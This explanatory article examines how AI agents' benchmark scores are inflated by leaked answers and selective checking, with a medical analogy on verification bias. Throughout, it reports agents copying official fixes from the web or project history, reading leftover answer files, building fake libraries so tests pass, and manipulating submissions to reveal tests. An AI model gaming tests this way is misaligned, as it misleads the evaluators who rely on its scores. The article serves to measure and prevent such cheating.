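
Finding the official answer immediately improved the agent's accuracy. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct 19% of the time at the step where it found the official answer and 79% of the time at the next step. The first figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted a step without an answer as wrong. Pages that contained only the question did not consistently help.

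They also gave the first 100 questions of MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, to three other agents:

| Agent | Questions where it opened a page with question and answer | Score with search | Score without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60 | 99% | 97% |
| Step Deep Research | 9 | 93% | 92% |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0 | 87% | not reported |

An agent can come across the answers to many more questions than it needs help with. Gemini opened a page with the answer for most of its 60 questions, but it already scored 97% without search, so web access can have added only about two points. On a harder test, the same rate of exposure could have raised the score much more.

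Benchmark developers have tried to keep their questions away from search engines, with limited success. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both require users to request access on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found that other people had uploaded open copies. Some of those copies lacked the canary string, a distinctive piece of text that marks a file for exclusion from AI training data. Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters and also checking retrieved pages for the exact wording of test questions.

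Wang and colleagues recommend that every agent search the same closed collection of documents, but the collection has to suit the test. Valyu had no leaks on MedQA, possibly because it appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, rather than the open web. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed articles.

### Answer files left in the test environment

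An agent can find the answer without using the web if the evaluator has left it on the machine. CAISI discovered that some agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file where someone had accidentally included it. The file wasn't part of the task, but agents could open it.

Leftover answers can be a larger problem in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on several kinds of computer task in *Maco-RL*. In one set of tasks, CodeWorld, the model had to add a complete feature to a software project. Some of the environments still contained code for that feature, for example in an installed copy of the project or in a folder of previously built files.

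In one early training run, the model recovered such code in 12.33% of all its CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward, so attempts with recovered code earned a reward about 5.3 times as often as the rest. CodeWorld tasks are hard. When Zhang and colleagues screened 3,122 of them with another, faster model, it failed all eight attempts at 2,566. If a model rarely solves tasks on its own, much of its reward comes from copying, so training can teach it to look for existing code.

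The figures come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of how often agents copy in tests. But Zhang and colleagues also saw models recover existing code during evaluations on SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench, a benchmark of similar feature-building tasks.

Evaluators can fix this by deleting the leftover material, but that is hard because a software project can leave copies of itself in many places. Zhang and colleagues removed the revealing history, built files, installed copies and duplicate source folders they had identified. An evaluator who hasn't read the logs may not know that such copies exist. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore recommends reviewing logs again whenever a new model takes a test, since the new model may find a file that earlier models overlooked. CAISI's AI reviewers checked logs more reliably when they had the intended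 solution for comparison.

### Answers supplied by the agent's developer

A language model needs software to act as an agent. This software passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results, and often adds instructions. On some public leaderboards, developers submit results from their own agent software, so they could include the answers in it.

In 2026, Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, corrected its version 2.0 leaderboard after the community identified three such cases. One agent, OB-1, had encrypted solutions stored in its program. Terminal-Bench removed it, and its developer, OpenBlock, later apologised publicly. Another agent, Pilot, had uploaded the folder containing each task's tests during setup. Its developer, QuantFlow, said this was an accident, and Terminal-Bench removed the entry but invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

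The third agent, ForgeCode, begins each task by writing an instruction file for the model. Terminal-Bench found several trials in which ForgeCode had downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench changed the scores for those trials to zero.

Stein and colleagues examined 364 ForgeCode logs while the agent was still first on the leaderboard, with 81.8%. In one trial, the instruction file contained a note that an earlier run had failed because it gave the wrong answer, along with the expected answer. The model submitted that answer and, as verification, looked it up in the same file. The wording of the note suggests that the answer came from an earlier graded run rather than from a web page, so ForgeCode may have had more than one source of answers.

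They estimated that ForgeCode would have scored 71.7% and ranked 14th without these files. To get this figure, they replaced the result of every trial whose log mentioned the instruction file with the result of the next-best entry that used the same model. The exact answers were clearly visible in only two tasks, so some of the replaced trials may not have involved cheating.

In these cases the answer is part of the index test, so cleaning the project history or the test machine doesn't remove it. Terminal-Bench now requires complete logs for every trial that passes, and an AI judge reviews them all. A trial scores zero if the model exploits a loophole, for example by finding the solution online. If the developer has altered the benchmark or given the agent information about specific tasks, Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission.

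Evaluators can also run every model with the same agent software, as CAIS does. This gives developers no chance to add answers, but it can remove legitimate advantages. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting solved 50.5% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks with CAIS's standard software and 54.7% with OpenAI's own.

### Grading in a clean copy

Blocking access to the answer can lead agents to look for other ways to pass the tests. After Dan and colleagues shut off the network, some agents could no longer download a software library they needed. A few built a fake version of it outside the project's code so that the tests passed on the agent's machine. Gemini did something similar on three tasks.

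The original grading program ran on the machine the agent had just used, so it would have accepted the fakes. Dan and colleagues instead save the agent's changes to the project, apply them to a fresh copy and run the tests there. All of these forgeries then failed because the fake libraries weren't part of the saved changes.

Grading in a clean copy of the project doesn't detect a leaked answer, because an official fix that the agent copied in will pass on any machine. Angulo and colleagues separate the two faults by whether the agent changes what it knows about the answer or what the grader does with an answer already given. Isolation and log review address the first, and clean grading addresses the second. An evaluator who closes the network but keeps the old grading method may replace the first fault with the second.

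### Writing new tasks

Evaluators can also write tasks whose answers aren't in any published benchmark yet. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes LiveBrowseComp, a search-agent test that uses only facts less than 90 days old. Experts check that each question is current, clear and difficult enough. Every model scored below 2% without web access. With web access, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older benchmark of the same type, although people found the two about equally hard.

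The Decoder attributes this difference to the models having learned many of BrowseComp's answers in training and using the web only to confirm them. The figures are therefore mainly evidence of training contamination. New questions also protect against leakage for a while, because no website has a copy of them yet. Once the developers publish the questions and answers, search engines can find them. Wang and colleagues found leaks even on recently released benchmarks.

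Bug-fixing tasks can't be new in the same way, because the tests that grade the agent usually come from the official fix. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes in their benchmark are older than the models they tested, so a model may have memorised some of them.

### When searching is part of the job

Programmers and doctors look things up all the time, so a test that forbids it may seem artificial. If a library has a bug that someone has already fixed, a sensible programmer installs the new version. CAISI accepts that some tasks need full internet access, and that for others, allowing it is the most realistic way to find out how much a model can do. In CAISI's logs, agents mostly used the internet to install software packages. In hacking tests, they also read documentation and used a public database to factor large numbers.

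Whether a search is fair depends on what the evaluator says the score measures, just as a diagnosis in a patient record can be a fair input for one purpose and a leak for another. On SWE-bench, an agent that searches for the fix and copies it hasn't shown that it could write one. If the evaluator wanted to know whether an agent can keep a company's software up to date, the same search would be a good solution.

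Han and colleagues similarly argue that Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA are meant to test knowledge and reasoning, and that their scores don't measure how well an agent searches or judges its sources. For search agents, they recommend benchmarks designed for finding information, such as BrowseComp. Even on these benchmarks, finding the answer key is no substitute for finding the evidence, since a user's own question won't have an answer key online.

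PubMedQA is harder to classify. Its questions ask about the findings of research articles, and the usual version of the test gives the model the article's abstract. An agent that finds the article has arguably done what a medical search tool should do, but Wang and colleagues count this as leakage if the page contains both the question and the answer. Their 78% is a serious fault if the score is meant to measure medical reasoning, but much less serious if it is meant to measure the ability to find published evidence.

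CAISI now sets network access according to the task. It runs coding tests fully offline, while agents in hacking tests can install packages and visit a list of approved sites. Even without network access, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks, though it may have remembered some of the fixes.

The instructions also have to match what the evaluators consider acceptable. CAISI never told models not to look up Cybench walkthroughs. In another hacking test, it forbade them to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, even though it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. It has since rewritten these rules, and it recommends enforcing them through log review so that a model can't gain an advantage by ignoring them. Angulo and colleagues don't count instructions as a safeguard, because they work only if the model obeys them.

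Evaluators may run the same benchmark under different rules. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' published logs that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify which setting to use.

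## How much of a reported score comes from reading the answer?

An agent's logs may show that it copied the official fix on hundreds of tasks, but it might have solved many of them by itself, so the logs don't show what it would have scored without copying. To estimate how much copying inflated the score, an evaluator has to quantify exposure, use and dependence, the three terms from the first section.

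### A formula for the inflation

Exposure, *e*, is the share of test items whose answer the model could reach. Use, *u*, is the share of those items on which it took the answer. Dependence is the difference between two pass rates on the items where it did so: *p₁*, the rate with the answer, and *p₀*, the rate the same model would have had on the same items without it. The leak changes nothing on the other items, so

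inflation = *e* × *u* × (*p₁* − *p₀*)

Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the answers to 50 of them are online. An agent looks up 20 of the 50 and passes 19 of those, but would have passed 12 unaided. The leak adds 0.5 × 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.07, or 7 points. The copying formula in the first section is the special case in which the model copies at random and every copied answer passes. An evaluator can learn something about *e* from a partial-input baseline and something about *u* from a log, but can get *p₁* − *p₀* only by comparing results with and without the answer.

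The same leak helps a weak model more than a strong one. Suppose two models use the leaked answer on the same 20% of tasks and pass 95% of those tasks. A model that solves 30% of tasks unaided gains 13 points, and one that solves 85% gains 2, so the gap between them shrinks from 55 points to 44.

That holds only if both models use the leak equally often. A stronger agent may be better at finding the answer, and if only that agent looks it up, the leak widens the gap. *p₀* covers only the tasks whose answers the model looked up. A model that searches only when it is stuck will have a lower *p₀* than its overall score suggests.

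How often a model uses an available answer depends on its instructions as well as on the model. The Decoder reports that Laguna S 2.1, a coding model from the company Poolside, searched for existing fixes so often during training that its cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks passed 50%. A small change to the prompt brought the rate below 2%.

### Cursor's audit and rerun

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, measured both the copying and its effect on the score. An AI auditor read the task and the full log for each of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, without seeing whether the run had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. When Cursor reran the test with the project history removed and network access limited to approved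 package sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

A score of 87.1% on 731 tasks is about 637 passes, and the model retrieved the answer in 63% of them, or about 401. The sealed run had about 103 fewer passes, a drop of 16%. If all the lost passes came from those 401, roughly a quarter of the retrieved passes depended on retrieval, and the model could solve the other three quarters without it. If Cursor had instead given no credit for any retrieved pass, the score would have been about 32%.

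The auditor found web look-ups in 57% of all runs and searches of the project history in 9%. If other kinds of retrieval were rare, *e* × *u* was between 57% and 66%, depending on how many runs included both. That puts *p₁* − *p₀* at 21 to 25 points.

The estimate of a quarter assumes that the auditor classified the passes correctly and that chance differences between the two runs were small. It also assumes that the sealed setup closed every route to the answer and took away nothing else. The true share is higher if a route stayed open, and lower if the agent lost access to something it legitimately needed. A fix the model remembered from training counts here as the model's own work.

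Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. It trains its own model, Composer 2.5, and the article recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But the article also reports an unflattering result for Cursor. Composer 2.5's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, a larger drop than Opus's.

### Other counts of copied fixes

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI made a similar comparison for the unnamed frontier model that had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those 351. The 114 it no longer solved are 32% of the copied solutions, or 15.6 points on a test of 731 tasks.

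Blocking only GitHub leaves other sources open, so some of the 237 may still have relied on a copied fix. Selection biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because all 351 had to pass the first time. That sets *p₁* at 100%, although a few would probably fail if the model copied the fix again.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) audited runs by DeepSeek and Qwen models on SWE-bench Verified from before they closed the network. The agents fetched the fix in 312 of 439 runs and edited a file afterwards in 310 of those. Of those 312 runs, 96% passed. If the same were true of Scale AI's model, its dependence would be about 28% rather than 32%.

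Of the runs that never accessed the network, 71% passed. The difference of 25 points can't be read as *p₁* − *p₀* because it compares different tasks, and the agents may have looked up the ones they found hard. Liu and Han discarded all of these results. They found the same behaviour in only 4 of 445 runs by Claude models, far below the rate Cursor found for Opus 4.8 Max. The models, tasks and agent software differed, so a rate of use from one study can't be assumed to hold in another.

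In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models with the channels through which answers could leak open, and then with them closed. According to a summary on Daniel Vaughan's website, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fell from 78.80% to 57.32%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly changed, going from 49.98% to 49.11%.

Vaughan reports, as do Dan and colleagues, that closing the channels turned 186 passes into failures and 15 failures into passes, a net loss of 171 tasks, or 23.4 points. But GLM-5.2's two scores correspond to 576 and 419 passes, a net loss of 157 tasks, or 21.48 points. Those scores would fit 172 losses and 15 gains, or 186 losses and 29 gains. Neither Vaughan nor Dan and colleagues explain the 14-task difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain by about two points.

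According to the summary, GLM-5.2 had also opened local answer files on 103 tasks and found answers online on 49. Together these cover at most 152 tasks, fewer than the 186 lost passes. The remaining losses could come from fixes in the project history, look-ups that the researchers missed, chance, or the loss of legitimate help. Random changes should produce about as many gains as losses, so the 15 gains suggest that chance played a small part.

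Zheng and colleagues also repaired 102 faulty tasks and reported the effect separately. The repairs raised GLM-5.2's score to 59.51%, offsetting about two points of the fall. Comparing a model's scores on the old SWE-Bench Pro and on Scale AI's revised version would mix the two effects.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) provide a less direct comparison in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They had language models judge 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. In a sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Claude Fable 5 took a shortcut on 36 of 49 tasks it passed, mostly by copying the fix from the project history. Its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 36 of the same 49 and took a shortcut on only 4. Fable 5 had taken a shortcut on 12 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 failed. GPT-5.6 Sol took shortcuts on 71 of 104 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra took none but passed 96.

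| Comparison | Passes with a copied fix or other shortcut | Lost without it | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max, open and sealed (Jain) | about 401 | about 103, net | 26% |
| Unnamed model, with and without GitHub (Dan and colleagues) | 351 | 114 | 32% |
| Fable 5, then Fable 5.1 (Luo and colleagues) | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra (Luo and colleagues) | 71 | at most 8 | at most 11% |

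The last two rows are weaker evidence because they compare a model with its successor, which may solve more tasks unaided. Luo and colleagues also warn that the models may not have had the same access to the network and the project history. Still, all four rows suggest that strong models on this benchmark mostly copied fixes for tasks they could have solved anyway.

That may not be true of harder tasks. In one task from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, an agent has to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot from its parts. Three models passed by downloading an existing description. When Luo and colleagues blocked network access and gave each model three new attempts, one of the nine attempts succeeded.

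### Changes in rank

Models differ in how often they look for the answer, so a leak can change their order. Jain gives results for 18 entries on SWE-bench Multilingual, which consist of six models at various effort settings. These five show the range:

| Entry | Open | Sealed | Rank when open | Rank when sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51% | 74.36% | 8 | 14 |
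| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 10 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 15 | 8 |

Opus 4.6 rose seven places because its score barely changed while other models' scores fell. Composer 2.5 went from 2.8 points ahead of it to 4.5 points behind. That reversal means more than the exact places, because only 1.9 points separate 8th from 15th in the sealed test.

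The leak also exaggerated the benefit of extra effort. With the channels open, Opus 4.8 scored 11.7 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort. In the sealed test, the difference was 7.7 points, about a third smaller.

GLM-5.2 still scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro after the leak was sealed, but its lead shrank from 28.8 points to 8.2. GLM had gained far more from the leak, which DeepSeek hardly used. Someone weighing price against performance might choose differently between the two after seeing the sealed scores.

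### How reliable are transcript audits?

An auditor can read an agent's logs, or transcripts, to estimate how often the agent used a leaked answer. The logs are long, so the auditor is usually a language model, which also makes mistakes.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) measured these mistakes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanned 1,081 transcripts for signs that an agent had improper access to the answer, and human reviewers graded 333 of them. With the human grades as the reference standard, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84%. Sonnet 4.6 missed more cases but raised fewer false alarms, with a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 95%.

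With these error rates, an audit can overstate or understate how many runs used a leaked answer. If 2% of runs did, GPT-5.4 would flag about 17%, with 11 false alarms for every correct flag. If 60% did, GPT-5.4 would flag 48% and Sonnet 4.6 only 27%. An evaluator who knows an auditor's sensitivity and specificity can correct for them, but both varied a great deal between benchmarks.

Some errors came from a lack of context. The scanners flagged almost every run on CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, because looking for hidden information is part of the task. A more specialised auditor that can compare runs with the official fix should do better, so these figures don't show that Cursor's 63% is equally unreliable. However, Jain doesn't report checking the auditor against human reviewers.

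The human grades aren't a perfect reference either. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that people can overlook a violation in a long transcript. Their reviewers could also see the scanners' verdicts while grading. If the verdicts swayed them, the scanners look more accurate than they are, which is called diagnostic review bias.

Luo and colleagues had a main judge give a verdict, another model argue the opposite case, and a third decide if the two disagreed. To check this process, two of the researchers separately graded 39 transcripts as legitimate passes, deliberate shortcuts, or passes that were undeserved for some other reason. They agreed on 31, and the AI judges gave the same verdict on all 31.

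That is a good result, but it leaves out the eight transcripts on which the researchers disagreed, probably the hardest ones. Even with no errors in 31 cases, the true error rate could be about 10%. One researcher was consistently stricter than the other, so the rate of cheating depends partly on how strict the reviewer is. In one CVE-Bench run, for example, an agent used a program's secret key that it had apparently memorized in training, and both the human reviewer and the scanners gave uncertain verdicts on whether this was a violation.

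Audits limited to successful runs also miss runs in which an agent tries to exploit a test and still fails it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports such runs. Leaving them out makes *u* look too low and *p₁* too high.

### What a rerun measures

In a paired rerun, the same model attempts the same tasks with the channel closed. The difference between the two scores estimates the whole product *e* × *u* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) without anyone having to classify transcripts. But agents' results vary from run to run, so part of any difference is due to chance.

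Liu and Han measured how much results vary by chance by repeating runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a median of 13% of results changed between pass and fail. On about 445 other tasks, the share was 6.3% to 7.6% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Most of these changes cancel out in the total score. A comparison on 445 tasks detects a true difference of about 5 points four times in five, while one on 45 tasks detects a difference of 13 points only about half the time.

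By this standard, Opus 4.8 Max's 14-point drop on 731 tasks is far too large to be due to chance. Some of the smaller drops on SWE-bench Multilingual could individually be due to chance, but all 18 entries scored lower in the sealed test, which would be very unlikely if sealing had no effect.

A rerun underestimates the inflation if the agent can still find the answer some other way. Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-Bench Pro task by removing the fix from the project history. They then replayed the commands an agent had used to exploit the task, and these no longer worked. But the repair had left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere on the machine, and one of seven new attempts found it. Evaluators therefore have to audit new runs on the repaired task as well as replay the old exploit.

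The rerun overestimates the inflation if closing the channel also removes legitimate help. Liu and Han encountered this problem with OpenCode, one of the agent programs they tested. OpenCode downloads its file-search program when an agent first needs it, so its search tools stop working without a network. Liu and Han therefore installed the program beforehand. Otherwise, an agent could have scored lower offline even if it had never copied a fix.

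Blocking the web can also remove part of the task. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes bug reports that link to images or other pages, which an agent without web access can't open. The researchers blocked the web anyway because they considered leakage the greater danger. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, also blocks web access, although its developers think it is valuable to such agents in ordinary use. In an earlier version, agents retrieved the original change to the project in 31% of runs, despite attempts to disguise where the task came from.

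To check whether closing the channel also removed legitimate help, evaluators can look at the tasks on which the agent never retrieved anything. Results on those tasks should change only by chance. If many more of them go from pass to fail than from fail to pass, the sealed test is also harder for an agent that doesn't read the answer, and part of the overall drop in score isn't inflation.

### Zero-credit scores

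A simpler correction is to keep the original run and count every pass with a leaked answer as a failure. This requires no further computing, and it is essentially how Aleithan and colleagues reduced SWE-agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that their percentages describe one agent with one model and don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

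Giving zero credit sets *p₀* to 0 in the formula, as if the model would have failed every task for which it took the answer. This gives Opus 4.8 Max a score of 32%, while the sealed run gave 73%. If an audit has found every leaked pass, the zero-credit score is a lower limit and the reported score is an upper limit. When a model copies often, these limits can be too far apart to be very useful.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published an extreme case. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The cheating included finding the expected answer in hidden source code and manipulating submissions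 to reveal the tests, so only part of the difference comes from leaked answers.

Zero credit also works for answers that a model remembers, where there is no channel to close. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, tested four base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model received some solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test with the official answers, and one reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

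The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options, and the official answer, and none of this had been in its input. They then marked all leaked questions wrong, which changed the average scores on 20 benchmarks as follows:

| Base model | Reported average | With zero credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.62 |
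| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 4.98 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.47 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, dropped from 100% to 3.66% because the model had written out 96.3% of the problems with their official solutions.

The results are strong evidence that ERNIE had seen the test, but they don't show that it is the weakest of the four, because it surely could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. If it could have solved about 69% of those that the correction marked wrong, it would still have come first, even if the other models kept their full scores. That isn't implausible, since all four models average around 80% on these benchmarks.

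The strict matching rule can also miss leaked questions, because a model may remember an answer without reciting the whole question, or may have learned a paraphrase. The rule also sometimes flags questions a model never saw. WinoGrande, a language benchmark, consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can easily write the other. The rule flagged 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked for all four models, but the researchers say these matches aren't evidence of contamination.

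Rules for agents can be even cruder. *Yet Even Less* describes marking a successful run as failed if the agent used either of two commands that display the project history. Programmers also use those commands to find out why code was written a certain way, so an agent can lose credit without having looked at the fix.

### Fresh and disguised tasks

Evaluators can also avoid the leak by testing the model on tasks written after its release. A lower score on the new tasks could mean that the old score was inflated or just that the new tasks are harder. For LiveBrowseComp, people attempted both the old and the new questions to compare their difficulty.

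Testing models on slightly altered versions of familiar tasks can help show how much they rely on memorised answers. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking* reports a replication in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops may overstate the effect of memorisation, because if the alterations made the tasks harder, a model that had memorised nothing would also have lost points.

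To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it. A class called `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The programs behaved the same way and contained the same bugs. The disguise lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

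They then disguised tasks from SWE-rebench that were newer than the models. Pass rates held up on these tasks, although the agents needed more work to navigate the code. So the disguise itself doesn't seem to make tasks much harder to solve, and most of the drop on SWE-bench Verified probably comes from the models' familiarity with its projects.

A model can be familiar with a project without knowing the fix. When Chen and colleagues asked the models about the tasks without showing them any code, each model recalled something specific about more than 65% of them, but often only which file or function needed changing. Each recalled details of the fix or its tests for more than 18%. A programmer who has worked on a project for years also knows where to look, and the disguise removes that advantage along with any memorised answers.

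## How do selective checking and the choice of test cases distort scores?

Even if no answer leaks into the input, researchers can distort a score through their choice of which results to check and which cases to include. Verification bias arises when they check only some results against the reference standard, or check different results against different standards. Spectrum bias arises when the mix of easy and hard cases in a study differs from the mix in actual use. Both biases are well known in medicine and also occur in AI benchmarks.

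### Checking only some of the results

A biopsy or an operation carries risks, so doctors mostly reserve it for patients who have already tested positive. A study that includes only those patients has partial verification bias. Kohn and colleagues describe an extreme case, a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen is a sign of appendicitis in children. The reference standard was an inflamed appendix seen during surgery, so all 1,366 children in the study had undergone surgery. The pain was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without, which makes it look useless as a sign. But surgeons rarely operate on children without that pain, so the study left out nearly all the healthy children who didn't have it.

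Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 200 of them test positive. Doctors check all 200 and find that 160 are sick. Of the 800 who test negative, doctors check only 80 and find that 8 are sick. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, applies the rate of sickness among the checked negatives to all 800. Since 8 of 80 is 10%, it estimates that 80 of the 800 are sick.

| | Checked people only | All 1,000 people, estimated |
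|---|---|---|
| Positive and sick | 160 | 160 |
| Positive and healthy | 40 | 40 |
| Negative and sick | 8 | 80 |
| Negative and healthy | 72 | 720 |
| Sensitivity | 95.2% | 66.7% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 94.7% |

Among the people who were checked, the test seems to catch almost every case but raise many false alarms. In the whole group, it misses a third of the cases and raises few false alarms.

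The correction assumes that checking depends only on the test result, so that among people who test negative, those whom doctors check are as likely to be sick as those they don't. If doctors instead picked the 80 who looked most unwell, the other 720 would be less likely to be sick. If only 2% of them were, the true sensitivity would be about 88%, and the correction would have made the test look much worse than it is. Researchers can sometimes allow for other reasons behind a check if they recorded them. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, for example, describes a version of the method for studies in which three screening tests influence who gets checked.

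The estimate also depends heavily on a few people. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for 8 sick people out of 80 runs from about 5% to 19%, which gives a range of 52% to 80% for the sensitivity. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) constructed a study of 500 patients in which a change from two missed cases to one raised the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors checked a tenth of them and the true AUROC was 0.75. The middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, about as wide a range as a study of 100 people would give if everyone were checked.

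One study of a swab test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Its researchers had found no missed cases among the people they checked. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%.

The correction is more stable when the checks turn up more missed cases. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of a heart scan in which the correction lowered sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised specificity from 13% to 67%. That study had 32 missed cases. According to Cronin and Vickers, 25 missed cases would have given a sensitivity of 68%, and 40 would have given 62%.

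### Different standards for different results

Researchers can keep people in a study by giving them a less invasive check. This can cause differential verification bias, in which positive and negative results are checked by different standards. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 958 adults that tested whether being unable to straighten the elbow indicates a fracture. All 647 who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an X-ray and 253 only had follow-up for later elbow problems. The X-rays showed fractures in 2 of the 58, and the follow-up found problems in 3 of the 253. Kohn and colleagues estimate that follow-up missed about six fractures, which were counted as correct all-clears.

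That makes both sensitivity and specificity too high. The same happens with mild appendicitis that clears up without treatment. A child with pain has surgery and counts as a correct detection, while a child with the same appendicitis but no pain recovers at home and counts as a correct all-clear. Both scores are too low when a disease becomes detectable only during follow-up.

Selective checking distorts an AI evaluation's score when a program grades every answer but experts review only the ones it marked wrong. Suppose the program passes a model on 800 of 1,000 tasks, but 40 of those passes and 60 of the 200 failures are mistakes. Experts who review only the failures add 60 passes and report 86%. Experts who review everything also remove the 40 mistaken passes and report 82%. The original 80% was closer to the correct score than the 86% from reviewing only the failures.

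The overstatement is smaller if the evaluator deletes the faulty tasks instead of changing their grades. Deleting only the 60 wrong failures gives 800 out of 940, or 85.1%, and deleting all 100 faulty tasks gives 760 out of 900, or 84.4%.

Experts can review a random sample of the 800 passes instead of all of them and scale up, as Begg and Greenes do with the negative results. If they find 5 wrong passes in a sample of 100, they can estimate 40 in total. The estimate is rough because 5 in 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%, and so with a corrected score between 77% and 84%.

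### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the code. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams, and its tests required a function called `get_annotation`. That name wasn't in the instructions, so correct solutions that used a different one failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the instructions left out, and a further 5.1% had other faults.

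The 59.4% covers only the tasks that o3 struggled with. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. Faulty tests of this kind make models fail, so they are probably much rarer among tasks that o3 always solved. But tests that let wrong solutions through would be concentrated among those tasks, which the engineers didn't review. On the original SWE-bench, such tests accounted for more than a quarter of the passes that Aleithan and colleagues examined.

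The audit supports OpenAI's main conclusion that the benchmark no longer measured progress among the best models. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and a model that solved every task except the 82 faulty ones would have scored only 83.6%. But the audit can't show whether correcting all the errors would have raised or lowered the scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July after auditing it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a broader procedure, in which an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

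This audit also looked for tests that accept incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher. The difference is about 39 tasks, so the count of undeserved passes depends a good deal on who reviews the tasks.

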